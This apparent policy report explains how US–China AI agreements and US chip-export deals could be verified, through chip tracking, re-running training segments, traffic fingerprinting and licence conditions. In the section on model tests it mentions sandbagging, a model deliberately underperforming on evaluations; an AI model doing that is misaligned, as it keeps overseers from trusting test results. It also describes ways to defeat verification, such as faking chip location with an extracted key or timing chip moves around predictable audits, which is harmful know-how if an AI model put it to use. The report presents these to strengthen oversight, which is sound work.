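A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark by fibre. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. If a chip next door to the landmark takes 2 milliseconds to sign its reply, the timing is also consistent with a chip 200 km away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, but the method can only identify the region a chip is in, not the building.

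An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. Because radio links are faster than fibre, a cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at 300,000 km per second. This raises the chip's maximum possible distance from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

Whether this is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the country the verifier wants to rule out. A chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in China, which is more than 1,500 km away. The same reply time to a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't rule out China, because the border is less than 200 km away. The verifier would need a reply within roughly 1 millisecond, which even a chip in Hanoi might not manage over an ordinary network.

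According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, the main weakness is that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the location. A small device near the landmark would then respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. An operator can also disconnect a chip from the internet, in which case the verifier sees that the chip has stopped responding and has to send someone to find out why. The poor precision has an advantage for a host state, which can show roughly where its chips are without revealing the address of a sensitive site.

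### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia now offers customers a form of this. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and signal delay.

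A program on the customer's servers sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also confirms cryptographically that the components are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) mentions no such check for Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100.

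TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 chips, which is roughly 0.5% of the world's stock. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. According to TecnoAndroid, it has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify location during government audits. The number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the tool detects diversion, because honest customers will install it. Detection is harder when a customer removes the software or resells the chips to someone who never installs it.

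Nvidia's announcement weakens an objection made in March 2026 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, that mandatory chip tracking is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

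### The US Chip Security Act

Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 May 2025, and a House committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

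It was still not law on 3 December, but that day Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding it to the final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

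The most recent full text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. Despite the name, this need not be anything on the chip. The options include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
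- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- signal-delay checks with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could choose different methods for different regions and buyers. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would resemble the register described above, but only the American government would hold it, and it would cover only exported chips because the text exempts those inside the United States. China could not use it to check American compliance with a treaty, and the text gives China no right to see the entries for anyone else.

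The department may not read the bill as an instruction to require two stronger measures: kill switches, which would disable a chip remotely, and location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This makes the law quicker to apply, but it leaves chips with only their existing protection against key extraction. The department could require better mechanisms later, after a study that may take two years and a further period of up to two years. If the bill becomes law at the end of 2026, those mechanisms may not arrive until the end of 2030.

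*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to these long deadlines and to the word "periodic". Audits at predictable times let a buyer move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about timing is sound, and the department could address it by writing short-notice audits into its rules.

The sponsors also hope tracking will lead to more exports. The version of the *Chip Security Act* from the Office of Rep. Huizenga (2025) says that tracking could allow partner countries to receive larger shipments. A host state in a supply deal would then have a reason to accept tracking that it might refuse from an international inspectorate.

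### Who has to agree, and what is ready

Each step needs something different from the owner of the chips, the host state and the chip maker.

| Step | Owner or operator | Host state | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and register | Reports its chips and every transfer | Makes reporting compulsory and shares the register | Supplies serial numbers and sales records |
| Visit, count and tamper check | Opens its halls and servers | Admits inspectors | Helps to identify genuine, unaltered chips |
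| Seals, cameras and monitored doors | Accepts the equipment | Lets inspectors receive the pictures | No permission needed |
| Design checks | Hands over the plans | Admits inspectors to the building site | No permission needed |
| Factory monitoring | No permission needed | No permission needed, unless the factory is there | Opens its production lines and records, with its own government's consent |
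| Signal-delay checks | Runs the software and keeps chips online | Lets the signals through | Provides the software and protects the key |

The methods that are ready soonest require the most from the host state. MIRI says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Counting from late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimate that signal-delay checks are two to four years away and tamper-evident chips one to five. Nvidia's product came sooner, but it addresses smugglers and careless customers, whereas their estimate is for a system that could withstand a major state's attempts to defeat it.

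Waiting for new chips would be even slower, because a new design takes more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. A quicker option, according to Scher and Thiergart, is to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installers would need physical access to every chip, so the verifier would have to find the chips first. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not built a backdoor into the processor.

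Koopmanschap and Barten sound more confident than Scher and Thiergart, who write that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research before they can be used. Koopmanschap and Barten consider today's methods technically sufficient to control known chips and track new ones. In their view, only the search for hidden chips becomes inadequate as the permitted amount of compute falls. The two pairs differ largely because they define success differently. If checks on a data centre, including checks on what its chips are computing, leave doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut its power. If chip tracking fails, they would stop chip production.

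Both fallbacks would work technically, but someone has to be able to order them. A state that is hiding a violation is unlikely to switch off its own data centre because inspectors have doubts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis, and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

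## Checking what the chips were used for

A chip count can't show whether the 12,900 chips in the earlier example spent 90 days on a forbidden training run or on answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, a verifier needs evidence about things far more sensitive than serial numbers, such as the developer's code, training data and model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three have relied on developers to report how much compute they use. None has set up an independent technical way to confirm those figures.

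### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues split the task into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- the developer really carried out the computations that it declared;
- those computations obeyed the rules;
- nobody used the known chips for anything else on a large scale;
- nobody has a large hidden cluster.

Chip counts and the search for secret sites address the claim about hidden clusters. The other three claims are about how chips are used. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strong evidence for two of these three claims is of little use without strong evidence for the third. "Large scale" here means thousands of AI chips working for several months. Some of the checks would miss smaller violations, which could fall within the margin of error.

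The rules also have to be specific enough to check. A treaty may aim to prevent dangerous models, but a verifier needs a claim such as "this run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two more examples: that a data centre is serving one particular model which has passed agreed tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification tools, but it reasonably argues that engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most, since some tools can check several kinds of claim and others only one.

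### One training run from declaration to test

Suppose a licence lets a developer train one model with up to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, forbids certain biological data and requires the finished model to pass safety tests. The developer plans to use 12,900 chips for 90 days.

Before the run starts, the developer declares the number of chips, the dates, the planned FLOP and the code. It can send a hash of the code instead of the code itself. A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The hash therefore commits the developer to one version of the code without revealing it. The developer does the same for its training data and for the model's starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

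During the run, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, logs the data used between copies, and sends the verifier a hash of each copy and log. With 10,000 copies over 90 days, it saves one about every 13 minutes. Devices on the data centre's cables hash the traffic, and meters record how much power the chips draw.

The verifier then picks some segments at random. The developer must send the actual code, weights and data for these segments to a trusted cluster, a group of computers whose results both sides accept and whose contents neither side can take away. The cluster hashes the files to confirm that they are the ones the developer committed to. It then repeats the 13 minutes of training and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy. If the developer used forbidden data in that segment and declared something else, the two sets of weights should differ.

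The sampling formula for missing chips applies here too. If the declaration is false for 1% of the segments, 300 random picks have about a 95% chance of including one of them. Re-running 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original computation, or about 390 chips running for 90 days. If the declaration is false for 0.1% of the segments, the verifier needs 3,000 picks for the same chance, which takes 30% of the original computation. Shorter segments reduce the re-computation but require more storage. If each saved copy is 10 terabytes, 10,000 copies need 100 petabytes and 100,000 copies need 1,000 petabytes.

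A re-run may not give the same numbers, because chips can combine and round their results in a slightly different order each time, so the verifier has to allow for small differences. It also needs assurance that the developer could not have produced a consistent set of records without doing the training. Researchers have proposed extra tests for this, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which would be enough.

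Verifiers should start picking what to check while the training run is still going. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model reports it too late to serve as a warning.

The verifier also has to look for undeclared computations. For example, a developer might declare 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips could have done 10²⁶ in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The chips may have only achieved 32%, and the verifier can test this explanation by timing the re-run segments. If similar chips reach 40% on the trusted cluster, the declared run should have taken 72 days, and the developer has to explain what its chips did for the other 18. Power readings also help because idle chips draw less power than busy ones.

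This check has a large margin of error. At this site, five percentage points of utilisation amount to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of that size could fit within the margin of error.

When training ends, the finished weights go to the trusted cluster for testing. The verifier can keep its questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them, and the cluster can limit its output to a pass or a fail so that the verifier can't use the questions to extract the weights. A hash of the tested weights would also let the verifier check later that the developer is serving the same model. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate, so this testing would be a big change.

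Even a pass in a well-run test may mislead, because the model may be sandbagging, or performing worse in the test than it is able to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists sandbagging among the open problems in model evaluation.

Finally, inspectors interview staff. Many people work on a large model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. Employees who have to keep up a false story may contradict one another. The parties can protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance on a narrow range of questions. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to become less useful as AI systems take over engineering work, because fewer people will then know what a developer is doing.

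| Step | Data it needs | Who can read the data | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Code, starting weights, training data | Developer | Hashes, number of chips, dates, planned FLOP |
| Records during training | Saved weights, data logs, network traffic, power use | Developer; the verifier may read the power meters | Hashes and power readings |
| Re-running segments | Code, weights and data for the chosen segments | Developer; the trusted cluster processes them | Match or mismatch, and running time |
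| Search for undeclared use | Chip count, power readings, running times | Both sides | An estimate of unexplained compute |
| Model tests | Finished weights, secret questions | Developer reads the weights, verifier reads the questions | Pass or fail |
| Interviews | What staff know | The staff themselves | Answers on the agreed subjects |

### Who runs the trusted cluster

The whole chain depends on a place where the code, weights and data can be in readable form without either side stealing them. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers because it has to trust the results. The inspected state controls the room they are in. It limits how much information can leave, searches staff for storage devices on their way out, and may have to shield the room against radio signals.

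To repeat a training segment faithfully, the verifier would ideally use the same kind of chip as the developer, but in a US–China agreement that chip may come from the other side's supplier and could contain hidden functions. One remedy is to have the developer convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, and then compare the results.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. Neither party would have access to the data inside. They describe two ways to ensure that the data sent there is the data the developer used. In the first, the AI chips would produce the hashes using confidential computing, an existing feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs. In the second, new equipment in the data centre's network would hash the traffic, so the verifier would not have to trust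 the AI chips. Both methods require the parties to inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

According to Harack and colleagues, nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation if an agreement started today, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. They consider agreements to share AI chips already verifiable, provided that the state sending the chips finds the risk of misuse tolerable. In a state-backed deal, this leaves the supplier to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a third country may disagree.

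### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the devices on the cables. Its Secure Gateway Device would sit between a data centre's internal network and the outside world and hash everything that passes in either direction. Before hashing a message, the device would rewrite the technical fields that could carry hidden information and remove any signals hidden in the message's timing.

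The verifier would receive only the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The developer could recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was leaving. The device would not need a processor that both sides trust. This matters because no one can reliably prove to a suspicious government that a complicated chip does only what its maker claims.

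The verifier could later ask for the messages behind a random selection of hashes, which would go to a secure cluster for checking. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 such requests would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is. This figure comes from the sampling formula, not from tests of a device. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

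The design aims to stop anyone from secretly sending results out through the monitored cables, but it doesn't directly reveal an undeclared computation inside the data centre. It also requires physical monitoring of the site to ensure that there is no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for a service that answers customers' requests. For a training run, it could record the data going in and the weights coming out, but the verifier would still have to re-run segments to learn what happened in between.

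The developer also has to keep all the traffic that the hashes refer to for as long as the agreement requires. A 100-gigabit link running at full capacity, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries about one petabyte a day. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* divides the work in the same way and places the evaluation in facilities with no outside network connection.

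### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle provide evidence on all four claims, so a verifier using several would have a backup if one failed. The grouping draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review when it appeared in July 2025.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
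|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Attackers may break them, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power and similar readings, to compare with the declared work | Wide margins of error; also needs trusted clusters |
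| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate disclosures by staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Slips and contradictions | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation | Third parties can't easily check it |

Six layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a 98% chance, but only if they failed independently. The first three all need hardware and software that the other side has not tampered with, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many technical methods share this weakness. The other three rely on people and fail for different reasons. They also make tampering riskier, since engineers who helped alter a chip or a sensor might talk.

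The chips' own security features would give the most precise evidence, because they record a computation directly, but they are also the hardest to trust. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute has already worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to pilot the technology for confidential safety tests. Those participants were cooperating, whereas a treaty verifier has to plan for a state that controls the building and may be attacking its own chips.

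### Costs and lead times

| Method | Stated cost or lead time | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Verification devices outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on data-centre computation, verified at scale | A few years of intense work | Harack and colleagues |
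| Meters built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely | Ansari |
| Replacing 4 million H100s if their security proves inadequate | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The estimate of several months for outside devices is the most optimistic, and it covers much less than a working system. A precise system could need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means millions of devices. Engineers would also have to find a way to analyse the data. A tap on the connections between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to sample heavily or process the data as it arrives. Baker and colleagues say no one has yet solved the next step, which is to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared work.

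Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. Counting a chip's operations in a way that its owner can't falsify still requires research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but the company designed them for finding faults, and the chip's ordinary control software can access them. Ansari also warns that a few firms may not dominate chip production for much longer. If other manufacturers catch up during the years it takes to develop these mechanisms, they may produce chips without them.

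Some simpler methods work now if the operator cooperates. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network activity. But if 20 of 1,000 jobs at a data centre were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested its accuracy when operators disguise their work. The software is better suited to deciding which jobs to examine than to proving a violation.

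Research funding has been small compared with these tasks. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for hardware that could enforce or verify rules, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025.

### Checking restrictions on research

An agreement that limits training runs may lose its effect as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less compute. Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how such restrictions could be verified.

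Monitoring compute is a poor way to detect AI research because some of it needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under four days at 40% utilisation. Even the proposal to monitor any group of more than about 16 H100s would miss such experiments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models would still need larger, more visible experiments.

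Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, many of which monitor people and organisations. An AI system could review a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Auditors could work permanently at major developers, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to make interviews practical. But AI systems may eventually do most of the research, and they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts.

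Some of these measures are much more intrusive than the checks on a training run. The auditors would follow a company's daily work, and monitoring software would run on employees' devices. Scher acknowledges that some of the mechanisms might turn out to be undesirable on closer study.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* in November 2026. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three approaches the United States and China could take, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They present these as complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

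The methods described so far fit these names fairly well. Auditors, interviews and supervised tests are forms of oversight, in which a verifier relies on people with access. Hashes, signed records and re-run segments are closer to proof, because the developer supplies evidence that others can check. Network taps, power meters and neutral data centres are infrastructure that the parties must install before they can collect evidence. One training run could need all three: equipment to capture the records, a calculation to check them, and people to investigate a mismatch.

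The proof-based approach has support in China, where Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Cryptographers call the strongest version a zero-knowledge proof. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps such proofs as a backup until they mature, and Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Both positions can be right, because proving a small computation is very different from proving a training run on thousands of chips.

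### Assurance and secrecy

The material a verifier wants to check is also valuable to spies. Anyone who copies a model's weights has a working copy of the model. Records of a service's traffic contain customers' questions and documents, and the same data centre may also do intelligence or military work.

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced a similar conflict between verification and secrecy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

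Daley argues in *War on the Rocks* that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because a rival can learn more from the same compliance data, including data it stored years earlier.

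Designs that limit what inspectors see can break part of this cycle. If the verifier re-runs 3,000 segments instead of 300, it can detect violations a tenth as large, yet its staff still see only results and running times. The improvement mainly requires more computation and storage from the developer. In privacy-preserving computation, as Lawfare explains it, a rival likewise sees the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data, but not the data.

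Daley's claim is more accurate for other parts of the system. Confidential computing encrypts data, including data that chips exchange, so the verifier can't interpret what a network tap records. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the encryption keys only to computers under the developer's supervision, or not using confidential computing in normal operation. Better security at AI companies creates a similar conflict. It protects model weights from theft but makes it harder for intelligence agencies to discover a violation.

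More detailed power readings narrow the margin of error in the search for undeclared computing, but they also show when a site is busy and when it breaks down. The parties could analyse the readings inside a trusted cluster and release only the conclusion. But that would concentrate more secrets in one place, where a single failure could expose several developers' models.

With secret tests, the developer also has to trust the verifier, because it can't see the questions and so can't be sure that they only test for compliance. If it could see them, it might train the model to pass. Limiting the output to a pass or a fail reduces what the verifier could steal. Harack and colleagues also suggest research into ways of showing that a secret test does what its owner claims.

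No design can settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley recommends that the parties measure what each method reveals beyond its intended answer, and that a jointly trusted panel test claims about how a state might cheat. He expects these steps to slow the cycle without stopping it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes more optimistically that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed successfully. That preparation includes private and affordable methods of checking hardware, and an incomplete early system that governments could quickly expand.

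These designs would be hardest to apply to military computing, because a state may refuse to reveal even where it happens. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They also want research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. Until such a method works, negotiators may have to exempt military sites, and a state could then use the chips there for a training run that the agreement forbids elsewhere.

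## What state-backed compute deals contain

Most of the checks described so far need a state or a company to open its data centres and records. A government that supplies AI chips can ask for some of that access in return. Since May 2025, the United States has agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and has announced security requirements each time. The public has seen press releases and one regulation, but not the agreements.

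### How a licence creates a right to monitor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries. The requirement also covers later transfers to another country, or to another company in the same country. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as regular reports on where the chips are. The buyer accepts these conditions to get the chips, and BIS gets information it could not otherwise demand from a data centre abroad.

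BIS requires a licence only for some destinations and for companies headquartered in certain countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule added five countries in November 2026. BIS cannot attach licence conditions to sales that don't need a licence.

BIS has published a detailed set of conditions for commercial sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The exporter must:

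- show that China will receive no more than half as much computing power, in that type of chip, as American customers have received;
- have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment;
- describe the buyer's physical security and its "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are checks on who its own customers are;
- list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is;
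- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips won't pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

The last two conditions go well beyond a chip count, since they cover who uses the chips and where the trained models go. But BIS gets this information from the exporter, who has to ask the Chinese buyer for it. BIS plans to check these statements routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, although the rule gives its officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

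The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It is unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* points out that Tencent received approval for 150,000 although the Pentagon had already listed it as linked to China's military. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military use.

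Licences for the Gulf states probably contain some similar terms. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has applied security and customer checks deal by deal. Many of these checks come from the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration rule that would have imposed them generally. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding that rule, two days before the United States and the UAE unveiled their first large project.

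### The UAE framework of May 2025

The US Department of Commerce's published text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has four short paragraphs. The United States promises to facilitate cooperation that includes a 1 GW AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. The text requires the project to meet "robust US security standards" and mentions "a set of joint commitments", but gives no details of either.

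The text gives no number of chips either. According to press reports in May 2025, the plan was for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Emirati AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. At 2 kW per chip, the 1 GW data centre could run about 500,000 chips and the whole cluster about 2.5 million, so the reported figure is at least consistent with the planned buildings.

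According to a longer announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the site and operate it with several American companies. The computing capacity is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments will cooperate on Know Your Customer checks. The announcement does not specify who approves the providers or who sees the results of the checks.

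The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave more detail two weeks later in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He described a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology. It involves regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight" by both governments. These are the closest measures to inspection in the published material on the framework, but he did not specify who the auditors are, how often they visit, or whether they can arrive unannounced or count chips.

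The framework also promised a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, about ten months after the announcement. American officials there called US commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to the State Department's account in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. A supplier that has promised continued access can still stop deliveries over a breach, but it then has to argue that the buyer failed to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult to do in public if the standard is secret.

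### The approvals for G42 and Humain

American companies received the first licences. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in October 2025 Washington approved chips for firms such as Oracle to use in the UAE, after the UAE agreed to make matching investments, but that G42 was still waiting for approval. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions".

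The US Department of Commerce approved G42 the next month, along with Humain, a Saudi AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS is to monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The statement does not specify what the companies must report or how often.

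People familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that the underlying agreements included terms against diverting chips to foreign adversaries. They declined to describe the specific conditions for G42 and Humain, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours more exports to the Gulf, urges the Commerce Department to publish the requirements.

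More is known about G42 because the company advertises its security. According to a company release carried by Medianet (2025), its chips were to run inside the Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 says it pioneered and which is approved under Commerce Department guidelines. G42 is also working on a "Common Operating Picture", a shared view of how its chips are being used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a system that uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). American partners would be able to see in real time whether only authorised users had access.

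If the system works as described, it would produce far more detailed evidence than a chip register. But the embassy's page is promotional and includes no test results. Accounts of the project's progress also differ. G42's November 2025 release described the Common Operating Picture as already developed, but the State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it.

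The project is also voluntary. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42's announcement set up a pilot for a possible voluntary model (The National, 2026). If G42 withdrew, BIS would lose the information and might have no violation to punish, unless it had also made the system a licence condition.

A private company, Microsoft, holds one of the few known audit rights. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to The Next Web. The two companies also signed what the UAE embassy calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls, after consulting the US and UAE governments. Microsoft has good reasons to look for misuse, but an outside government might not accept its word because it is an investor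 in G42 and has a seat on G42's board.

Humain has disclosed less. It has publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. A verifier can learn something from this promise about where Humain's chips will come from, but not about how Humain will use them.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to approved recipients in the UAE. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support for American operations against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute doubted that helping in a war showed the UAE could secure a data centre, according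 to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Semafor noted that no other state in the Middle East has this status.

The full rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), approves three kinds of recipient. The first is the UAE's government agencies, including its defence ministry and armed forces but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The second is G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The third is eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Any other recipient in the UAE still needs a licence, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

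The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can buy. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, which would change the ownership recorded in a register for chips that remain in Abu Dhabi.

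Several duties remain without a licence:

- The exporter must make sure that the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list.
- Bans on forbidden uses and users still apply, so approval does not allow a sale that those rules prohibit.
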